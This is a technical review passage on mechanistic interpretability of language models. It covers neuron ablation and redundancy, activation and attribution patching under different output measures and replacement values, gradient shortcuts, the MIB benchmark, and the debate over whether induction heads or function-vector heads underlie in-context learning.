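Selective units do matter in some language models. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models on 67 points of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activation magnitudes differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, measured by a t-statistic (the mean difference divided by its standard error). They then set these units to zero and tested whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence in each remaining pair a higher probability.

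Ablating the most selective units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral to 0.76 in DeepSeek. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much accuracy fell on a point of grammar and how consistently they found the same units for it using different sentences.

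*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues against this kind of experiment because setting units to zero can put a model in a state it never reaches in normal use, and a few units with extreme activations could account for the damage. It was criticizing a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose selection method Kryvosheieva and colleagues adapted. The newer study's results partly answer the objection. Replacing the selected units' activations with their averages also did more damage than removing random units. When the researchers split grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups, the method chose almost entirely different units each time, so it doesn't just keep picking the same outliers. However, the random units were not matched to the selected ones for activation size.

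Ablation can mainly damage one language or type of task, much as it can damage single classes in image networks. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing the two SAE features most specific to a language raised the model's loss much more on that language than on others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing neurons selected for language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Those neurons were selected by a gradient estimate of their effect, not by how selectively they respond.

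The score used to choose neurons can change the conclusion of an ablation study. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for language-selective neurons in 17 models, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured the loss on each language. The damage was asymmetric between languages, but the direction of the asymmetry reversed when they ranked neurons by the difference in activation instead of by gradient times activation.

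### Choosing neurons by activation or by gradient

The largest comparison of this kind is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for "communities", small groups of neurons that work together on many different prompts. For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the last token and kept the top five in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected and clustered the resulting graph into communities of up to 128 neurons.

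Their main measure is coverage, the share of new prompts that at least one community "explains". A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of one or more layers:

- Removing the community changes the model's prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7, where 0 means no change).
- Removing all the other neurons in those layers changes the prediction little (at most 0.2).
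- Removing the community along with those other neurons changes it substantially (at least 0.7).

The last two tests keep a few neurons that rank highly on over 20% of prompts. The third test is needed because keeping a community would prove nothing if the model could work without those layers entirely.

Shilov and colleagues ran the whole procedure with each of eight scores and tested the results on the same 852,263 prompts. The figures below are for the best 10,000 communities under each score.

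| Score used to choose neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
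| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Every score that uses a gradient did at least twice as well as every score that doesn't. Standardising the activations, which shows how unusual an activation is for that neuron, didn't help, and neither did accounting for how strongly the neuron writes to the model's vectors. But multiplying the gradient by the activation raised coverage from 6.31% to 9.94%.

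The shuffled communities are a stricter baseline than randomly chosen neurons. Shilov and colleagues made them by taking the successful communities from the best score and exchanging neurons between them within each layer, so they contain only neurons already identified as influential using a gradient. Activation-only scores do slightly worse than these shuffled communities, but this doesn't show that they do worse than random neurons.

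The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they estimate a neuron's effect on the prediction, which is also what the tests measure. Most people mean that effect when they say "responsible", so the advantage is not unfair, but it makes the result less surprising. The activation scores measure how active a neuron is on one prompt, not how selective it is for a concept across many. A good selectivity score might do better than 2.7%, but this experiment did not include one.

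### Why removing a selective unit may do little harm

One explanation is redundancy, and Shilov and colleagues give an unusually clear example. Six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers removed all the other neurons in those layers, except the always-active ones, and then tested all 64 subsets of the six. The table gives the average KL divergence from the model's normal prediction for some of these subsets. Neuron 11888 is the one in layer 14.

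| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Neuron 11888 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 restores most of the prediction when it is the only one left, but removing it alone from the full set changes almost nothing. Removing it along with the neuron in layer 5 raises the divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raises it to 2.20. By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

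Amjad and colleagues found redundancy on a larger scale in the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network. The 100 highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 neurons before the network could no longer classify images.

Other units can also compensate for a removal by changing their activity, as backup attention heads do. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that later layers can recover from disturbances in early ones. Retraining gives a model even more opportunity to adapt. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes zeroing the weights of neurons selective for a semantic role, such as the agent or location of an action, and then fine-tuning the model on the task. Removing the location neurons had almost no effect, and removing the agent neurons improved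 performance on agents by 14.4% in the largest model. Because training continued after the removal, these results can't show whether the original model used the neurons.

A third possibility is that the researcher measured damage on the wrong task. The bed unit is good evidence that this happens, since it would look unimportant if only overall accuracy were measured. But the wrong task cannot be the whole explanation, because selectivity is only weakly related to damage even on the worst-hit class.

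Finally, later layers may not use the unit's activity. The poor coverage of activation-only scores fits this explanation, as it suggests that many highly active neurons have little influence on the prediction. But this is hard to establish for any particular unit, because a researcher first has to rule out the other three explanations. Wu and colleagues found that forcing the most concept-selective neurons to a fixed activation did not produce the concept on its own, but it did degrade the model's text, which shows that later layers respond to those neurons.

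A null result from removing one unit therefore doesn't show that the unit does nothing. The experiment measures what the unit adds when every other unit is in place, and neuron 11888 adds almost nothing then. Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure, since it doesn't change if removing a unit lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 60%. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* found the effects of single neurons too small to measure reliably. Removing units in groups helps only if the group includes the units that can replace each other. Testing every subset was practical for six neurons, but 30 neurons have over a billion subsets.

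## Patching experiments under different output measures, replacement values and gradient shortcuts

Ablation and patching measure effects on the output directly, but a researcher still has to choose how to measure the change in output, what to replace the component's activation with, and whether to run each intervention or estimate its effect from a gradient. Each of these choices can change which components rank highest.

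### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. It then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. In the shopping example, suppose that the clean prompt calls for "Mary", and that a corrupted prompt, in which Mary is the one giving the drink, calls for "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, restores one component's clean activation and measures how far the model moves back towards "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three measures:

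probability effect = P(Mary, patched) − P(Mary, corrupted)

logit-difference effect = LD(patched) − LD(corrupted), where LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

KL effect = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

KL divergence compares whole output distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)] over all tokens t, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. All three effects are positive when the patch moves the model towards its clean behaviour.

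The measures can give different results. Suppose a model assigns probability only to these two names, so that P(Mary) = 1 / (1 + e^(−LD)), where LD is the logit difference. LD is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. Restoring one component raises it by 1.5. Restoring another, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer, lowers it by 1.5.

| Measure | Corrupted run | Supporting component restored | Opposing component restored |
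|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3.5 | −2.0 (effect +1.5) | −5.0 (effect −1.5) |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.0293 | 0.1192 (effect +0.0899) | 0.0067 (effect −0.0226) |
| KL divergence from clean run | 3.3 | 1.9 (effect +1.4) | 4.7 (effect −1.4) |

The two components have equal and opposite effects on the logit difference, but the opposing one has only a quarter of the other's effect on probability. "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.0293, so no component can lower it by more than that. If a stronger corruption makes the logit difference start at −7.6, "Mary" starts at 0.0005, and the opposing component lowers this by only 0.0004, although it still lowers the logit difference by 1.5.

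### Heads that push against the right answer

This happens in real models. Wang and colleagues traced the name task, which researchers call indirect object identification, to a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head number, both counted from zero) are "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are "negative name movers", which lower the right name's logit and make the model perform worse.

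Zhang and Nanda corrupted 500 prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Head 11.10 was detected under logit difference and KL divergence, but not under probability. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so no effect could be below −0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, about three quarters of the largest possible drop, but the cut-off was −0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. Neither negative head was then detected under probability, though both could still be detected under logit difference.

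Heimersheim and Nanda give a more general reason to prefer logit differences. Components add their outputs to a shared vector, and the logits depend on this vector almost linearly, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference. The resulting change in probability depends on everything else in the model, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

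Logit difference also ignores components that raise both names equally, such as a head that only signals that a name should come next. Probability and KL divergence may pick up such a head. But logit difference, unlike probability, can make damage to the model look like partial recovery. The corrupted model strongly favors the wrong name, so a patch that simply damages the model will lower that name's logit. In the example above, a patch that made every token in the vocabulary equally likely would raise the logit difference from −3.5 to 0, halfway to the clean value, although the model would have become useless. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. They also advise against accuracy for exploratory work, because it misses large effects that fall just short of changing the answer and can credit the whole change to whichever component pushes the answer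 past the threshold.

### How much the list of heads changes

Readers can use the published lists to compare the effects of changing the measure and changing the words in the prompt. In the second experiment below, Zhang and Nanda kept the second "John" but replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names.

| Words changed | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
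| Second "John" | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | KL divergence | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Probability | 9.9 | none |

In the first experiment, two of the three measures give identical lists of heads, and the third list lacks only head 11.10, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.86. In the second experiment, the probability list includes one of the five heads on the logit-difference list. The logit-difference lists from the two experiments share three of nine distinct heads, an overlap of 0.33.

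The choice of replacement words matters because a patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Changing the second "John" changes which name appears twice. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 carry that information and direct the name movers away from the repeated name. Replacing the first two names changes the names that the name movers copy. Neither experiment found the whole circuit, and someone who ran only the first would have missed two of the three name movers under every measure.

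These lists exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because with a fixed cut-off a small difference in score can decide whether a head is listed. Head 11.10 narrowly missed the cut-off for probability, and may well have been among the lowest-ranked heads anyway.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In an earlier, well-known use of patching, Meng and colleagues proposed that a model recalls a fact in its early and middle MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that contain the neurons) while it processes the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at a single token position. They then added up the effects over all layers for the subject's last token and divided by the total for its middle tokens.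 A ratio above 1 means that the last token had the larger total effect.

| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to its tokens | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looks over four times as important as the middle ones with replaced subjects and probability, but less important than them with noise and logit difference. Changing only the measure changes the ratio by a factor of more than two in each row. Probability also made the last token look more important with other numbers of layers and in a second model, GPT-J. Both models are small and old by current standards, so these figures don't show how large the difference would be in today's models.

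The type of corruption changed the results across layers as well as tokens. Noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as replacing the subjects did. The opposite happened for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where replacing the numbers produced peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate how concentrated a computation is.

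Noise can put a model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text, and Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in the name task. On clean prompts, the name movers give 58% of their attention to the right name. After a name swap, they attended to the other name in the same way. With noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

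Restoring several layers together also makes the peak higher. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, respectively. The peak was weak when Zhang and Nanda restored single layers. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a function that no single layer performs, or that restoring a whole window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. In either case, the effect of restoring a window can't be attributed to its centre layer alone.

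### Zero, average or counterfactual activations

Removing a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the usual replacements remove different things. Suppose two units each add their activation to the logit difference. Unit D's activation is 6 on every prompt. Unit E's is 3 on this prompt, 1 on average and −1 on the counterfactual prompt, where the other name is the correct answer.

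| Replacement value | Effect of replacing D | Effect of replacing E |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 3 |
| Average over the dataset | 0 | 2 |
| Activation on the counterfactual prompt | 0 | 4 |

Zero-ablation ranks D first, while mean-ablation and counterfactual replacement rank E first. D supplies a constant that the model may well need, but that constant carries no information about this prompt. Mean-ablation removes everything that distinguishes this prompt from typical ones, while counterfactual replacement removes only what distinguishes it from one other prompt.

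Real effects can differ by much more than in this example. For the 188 English neurons described earlier, replacing activations with averages over other languages did more than 100 times as much damage as setting them to zero.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested how the replacement value affects ranking methods. They kept each method's top-ranked components, replaced all the others and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. Gradient methods that did well with counterfactual replacement did much less well with zeros. One of these was expected gradients, which takes a gradient at a random point between the two prompts. With zeros, it did much worse than AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The best method with one replacement value may therefore not be the best with another. Arora and colleagues did not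 test replacement with averages. *MIB* includes averages and "optimal" ablation, which replaces a component with a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible, but finding those constants takes too much computing time in larger models.

The two replacements also have different accuracy floors. If a researcher replaces every component's activation with its counterfactual value, the model gives the counterfactual answer, so it almost never prefers the right one. If the researcher sets every activation to zero, the model has no information about either answer and prefers the right one about half the time. Arora and colleagues therefore rescaled the zero-ablation accuracies on some of their tasks. Without that correction, a poor ranking could look acceptable just because the test used zeros.

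Even with the same counterfactual activations, a ranking depends on which components the researcher replaces. Arora and colleagues trained one ranking to preserve the original answer when they replaced all but the top-ranked components, and another to produce the counterfactual answer when they replaced only the top-ranked components. Each ranking did better than the other on the test it was trained for.

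### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

To cover every head, every MLP block and the input, direct patching takes 157 runs per pair of prompts in GPT-2 Small and 1,057 in Llama-3.1-8B. Single neurons would require hundreds of thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together in three steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, and save all the activations.
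2. Run one backward pass on the clean prompt to find the slope of the logit difference with respect to each activation.
3. For each component, multiply the difference between its two saved activations by the slope.

This is the gradient formula from the worked example, with the activation on the counterfactual prompt as the baseline.

Integrated gradients replaces this single slope with an average. The researcher mixes the input vectors of the clean prompt, b, and the counterfactual prompt, s, in m steps,

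xᵢ = (i/m) b + (1 − i/m) s, for i = 1, …, m,

runs a backward pass at each mixture and averages the m slopes before multiplying.

The output measure affects how accurate the gradient shortcut is, as well as what it estimates. In the two-name model, suppose a component's activation moves evenly from its counterfactual value to its clean one, and the logit difference rises evenly with it from −3.5 to 3.5. The probability of "Mary" then rises by 0.94. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit difference is P(1 − P), which is only 0.028 at either end, so attribution patching estimates the change as 7 × 0.028 = 0.20. Averaging the slope over five steps gives an estimate of 0.93. If the researcher measures the logit difference instead, the slope is 1 everywhere, and a single gradient gives the exact answer, 7.

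In a real model, the logit difference is not linear either. The common formula for integrated gradients is also only approximate for internal components, because it multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation, and the activation may change by different amounts at each step. Arora and colleagues note that the exact version multiplies the slope by the change at each step, but that the two versions agree closely in practice. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead adds a second-order correction to attribution patching.

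A method's name doesn't always make clear where the slope is measured. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that, in the benchmark's code, attribution patching takes the slope at the original prompt, while integrated gradients with a single step takes it at the counterfactual prompt. Under the formula above, a single step would take it at the original prompt. Two papers could therefore both report a one-step gradient score but measure the slope at opposite ends of the path.

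### Results on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* tests rankings by keeping only the top-ranked components intact, replacing all other activations with counterfactual ones, and measuring how well the model performs. Arora and colleagues added more tasks and a score called compactness. For each size of top-ranked list, they calculate the share of prompts on which the model still prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one. They then average these shares over list size on a logarithmic scale, so that short lists count as much as long ones.

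The table gives average compactness in Llama-3.1-8B for four tasks on subject–verb agreement and four on arithmetic, which include adding months and hours.

| Components ranked | Tasks | Integrated gradients | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Agreement | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Arithmetic | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| MLP neurons | Agreement | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| MLP neurons | Arithmetic | 0.52 | 0.34 |
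| SAE features | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SAE features | Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The extra backward passes help little on agreement. On arithmetic, attribution patching scored about 0.02, no better than a random ranking of heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods rank MLP blocks differently from the stronger ones, but not attention heads. This may explain why attribution patching fails so completely when the components are whole blocks. A model may need a particular block for almost any task, so if a method ranks that block near the bottom, every list without it will fail, however well the method ranked the heads. Misranking one neuron does much less harm.

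The stronger methods include direct interventions and methods that learn a "mask", a number for each component that determines how much of its own activation it keeps. Arora and colleagues' own method learns a mask. At each training step, it picks a random list size, partly replaces the components that rank too low to make the list, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It had the best overall results on the benchmark, as expected, since it trains on nearly the same thing the benchmark tests.

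On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the methods largely agree about the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The clearest exception is the name mover 9.6. AttnLRP, the mask-learning methods and the new method rank it high, while integrated gradients, expected gradients and direct interventions rank it among the lowest of the 157 components. The gradient shortcut can't explain the low ranking, because the direct interventions that integrated gradients is meant to approximate also rank the head low.

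Redundancy may be part of the reason, because backup heads can hide the effect of replacing a single head. A mask-learning method scores the head while many other components are also missing. But AttnLRP doesn't replace anything and still ranks head 9.6 high, and redundancy would normally push an effect towards zero, not to the bottom of a signed ranking. The choice of prompts could also contribute. Zhang and Nanda missed head 9.6 under every measure when they changed the second name, but found it in five of six combinations of corruption and measure when they changed the first two names. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other. The methods can also agree with one another but disagree with the published circuit. All of them rank head 11.2 very low, although the circuit includes it as a backup name mover.

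Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared a gradient shortcut with exact interventions more directly. They copied a component's weights, instead of its activation, from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model, then measured how much this restored an internal signal associated with following an instruction.

| Model | Top-20 heads shared | Top-1,000 neurons shared | Time for all neurons, exact | Time, gradient |
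|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

These overlaps are far above chance, and the shortcut takes far less computation. But about a third of the top 20 heads differ, as do half of the top 1,000 neurons in the largest model. Sun and colleagues use the shortcut to select candidates and then test the highest-ranked ones exactly. This corrects false positives but misses any component that the shortcut ranks too low to be tested.

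### When the choice of measure matters less

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between looking for a circuit and confirming one. To look for a circuit, a researcher patches one component at a time and compares partial effects, and the wrong measure can give misleading results. To confirm a circuit, the researcher replaces everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour survives. The answer should then be close to yes or no, and they expect all the measures to agree. They base this on their experience, not on a systematic comparison.

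A test by Arora and colleagues partly supports this. They trained their method with five different objectives, including logit difference, KL divergence and the log-probability of the right answer. Average compactness over ten tasks was between 0.52 and 0.53 for all five, so each objective produced short lists of components that preserved the answer about equally well. The lists may still have contained different components, since different sets can work equally well.

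The benchmark's original score, by contrast, varied from 0.96 to 1.67. It measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains, averaged over list sizes, and it can exceed 1 if a list leaves out components that push against the right answer. The ranking trained on logit difference scored 1.67 and the one trained on KL divergence scored 0.98. The second score is probably lower because KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, including an improvement, so training on it doesn't favour leaving out the opposing components. As in Zhang and Nanda's experiments, these components seem to account for much of the disagreement between measures.

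The strongest components can also stand out under every setting. Zhang and Nanda studied a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They detected between two and eleven heads at the last token, depending on which of three measures and two types of corruption they used. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 were on every list, usually with the largest effects. Earlier work had found that these two heads copy the answer directly.

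Sun and colleagues report similar stability for the later layers, which turn the instruction signal into text. They measured component effects there with KL divergence and separately with the projection of activations onto a direction, and found "qualitatively similar patterns". That is weaker evidence than a measured overlap, but the two measures are quite different, since one uses the output distribution and the other an internal vector.

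Sun and colleagues found a much larger difference between patching activations and patching weights. On a task that requires answers in capital letters, the top components were mostly heads and neurons in the middle layers when they patched activations. When they patched weights, the top components shifted towards neurons in early layers, and the two lists had limited overlap. They suggest that the early neurons produce the signal and the heads pass it on, in which case both lists could be right. To check this, they traced which neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. On the capital-letters task in the 3B model, an average of 51% of the traced neurons were also on the weight-patching list. The average over all six tasks was 35%, so this interpretation explains only part of the difference between the lists.

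## Attention heads credited with in-context learning

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model continues with "Cairo". It has picked up the task from two examples without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. Researchers have credited two groups of attention heads with this ability. They used a different score to find each group, and the two scores rank mostly different heads highest.

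### The induction score and the function-vector score

The induction score measures where a head looks. Take a prompt of random words, given twice: "lamp river seven lamp river seven". A head that wants the next word right can, on reaching the second "lamp", attend to "river", which followed the first "lamp". For n random tokens repeated once,

induction score = (1/n) Σ A(i′ → i + 1),

where A(i′ → i + 1) is the share of attention that goes from the second copy of token i to the token after its first copy. The score lies between 0 and 1.

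The function-vector score measures what a head's output does. Suppose the prompt is "hot: cold, big: small, up:", and the right answer is "down". A researcher averages the head's output over many correctly labelled antonym prompts. The researcher then shuffles the answers in the examples ("hot: small, big: cold, up:"), so that they no longer show the task, and puts the average in place of the head's own output:

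function-vector score = P("down", output replaced) − P("down", shuffled prompt).

This is activation patching with an average as the patch. The name comes from Todd and colleagues, who summed the best heads' average outputs and found that the resulting vector could make a model perform the task without any useful examples.

A head can have a high induction score without copying anything. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*) found that two of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in a 1B-parameter model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. In a second model, which the researchers had trained in a way that discourages copying, six of the ten did.

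### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, as well as to have the right attention pattern. They also knew of two ways to measure in-context learning. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of right answers after a few examples. They chose the other, which researchers now call the token-loss difference:

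token-loss difference = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token).

Loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The difference in loss measures how much a longer text helps prediction. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

In every model with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the geometric average of the correct token's probability is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period.

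One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor the improvement in in-context learning. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to record which token came before each position. When the researchers changed the architecture to give heads direct access to the previous token, one-layer models also showed the improvement. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference.

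"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for large models and rates that part of its case as correlational. An alternative it raises is that models might learn to combine heads across layers at the point in training when induction heads form, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The paper's best hint that induction heads do more than copy comes from a 13B-parameter model. One head with a high induction score also handled invented categories, such as "colour, then animal", and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category.

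### Two nearly separate lists

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) computed induction and function-vector scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared the top 2% of heads on each. In seven models, the two lists had no heads in common. In the other five, 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads.

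The two scores are still related. In most of the models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads were about as high on the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, those percentiles correspond to ranks between about 50th and 100th, too low for the top 2%, which includes only about 20 heads. Two random sets of 20 heads from such a model would also share only 0.4 heads on average. The empty overlaps are therefore weak evidence that the two groups are mutually exclusive.

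Yin and Steinhardt tested which group matters more for few-shot accuracy by removing 1–20% of heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measuring accuracy on 19 tasks. They had used none of these tasks to compute the function-vector scores for choosing heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads.

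Some of that second effect could have come from heads that score high on both measures. The researchers therefore repeated the test, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and keeping the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a lot. Before these exclusions, the two groups had similar effects in the 70M-parameter model, which may help explain why earlier work on small models credited induction heads with in-context learning.

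### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

The two measures of in-context learning point to different heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in three newer 3B-class models. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads for the token-loss difference.

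Part of the explanation is that a difference cancels any damage that is equal at both positions. With invented numbers:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

Removing the function-vector heads does more harm at both tokens, but only removing the induction heads lowers the difference. Something similar seems to happen in practice. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. In their conventionally trained model, function-vector heads were still more important than induction heads even for late tokens.

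Repetition in the training text is the other part of the explanation. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage, so a model could predict them by copying. When they computed the token-loss difference only on tokens that copying would get wrong, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump during training.

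Each score therefore does best on the measure closest to it. A function-vector score measures a head's effect on answers to few-shot prompts, while an induction score picks out attention suited to copying. This doesn't undermine Yin and Steinhardt's result, because most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy. But Olsson and colleagues' ablations were evidence about something other than few-shot accuracy.

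### Stronger induction scores without better performance

If induction heads were responsible for in-context learning, training that strengthens them might be expected to improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this using the same compute for every model of a given size. They mixed short snippets into the training text, each made of 20 random tokens repeated once, and phased them out as training progressed. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or mixed forward and reversed repeats.

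In models with 0.13B and 0.5B parameters, the snippets made high induction scores appear in earlier layers. The snippets did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, the 1B model trained only on natural text did best. However, the snippets replaced some natural text, and losing that text could have hidden a small benefit.

Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and measured the percentage change in performance on the 19 tasks. The last column gives the change from removing the high-scoring heads minus the change from removing random heads.

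| Model | Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 |
| 0.13B | With repeated snippets | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| 0.5B | Natural | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| 0.5B | With repeated snippets | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| 1B | Natural | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| 1B | With repeated snippets | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |

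They conclude that the models trained on natural text relied most on their induction heads, although the snippets had made such heads more visible. The first column of results supports this at every size, but the last column shows the opposite at 0.5B. At 1B the natural-text model also had the higher peaks in induction score, so the stronger signature accompanied the greater reliance. Only the smallest model clearly combines a stronger signature with less reliance, and removing random heads from its natural-text version *improved* performance by 17%, which suggests that the results are noisy. The finding that stronger signatures did not improve performance is better supported.

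This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's results. Sabry and Belz did not spare heads that also had high function-vector scores, and when Yin and Steinhardt did not spare them, they also found that induction heads mattered more than random ones.

### Heads that represent a pattern and heads that produce the answer

A head's output can represent the task while contributing little to the answer. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, using 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models saw three solved examples of a pattern, then had to complete the same pattern with other words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk".

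The researchers gave each head a concept score, which is high if the head's outputs are similar for prompts that share a pattern and different for prompts that don't. The 1,200 prompts used English words, German words or symbols, with and without answer options, so a head that tracked only the vocabulary would score low. A patching score, computed much like the function-vector score, measured each head's effect on the right answer. A third score compared the head's outputs with recordings of brain activity from people doing the same task. The researchers then set heads to zero in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

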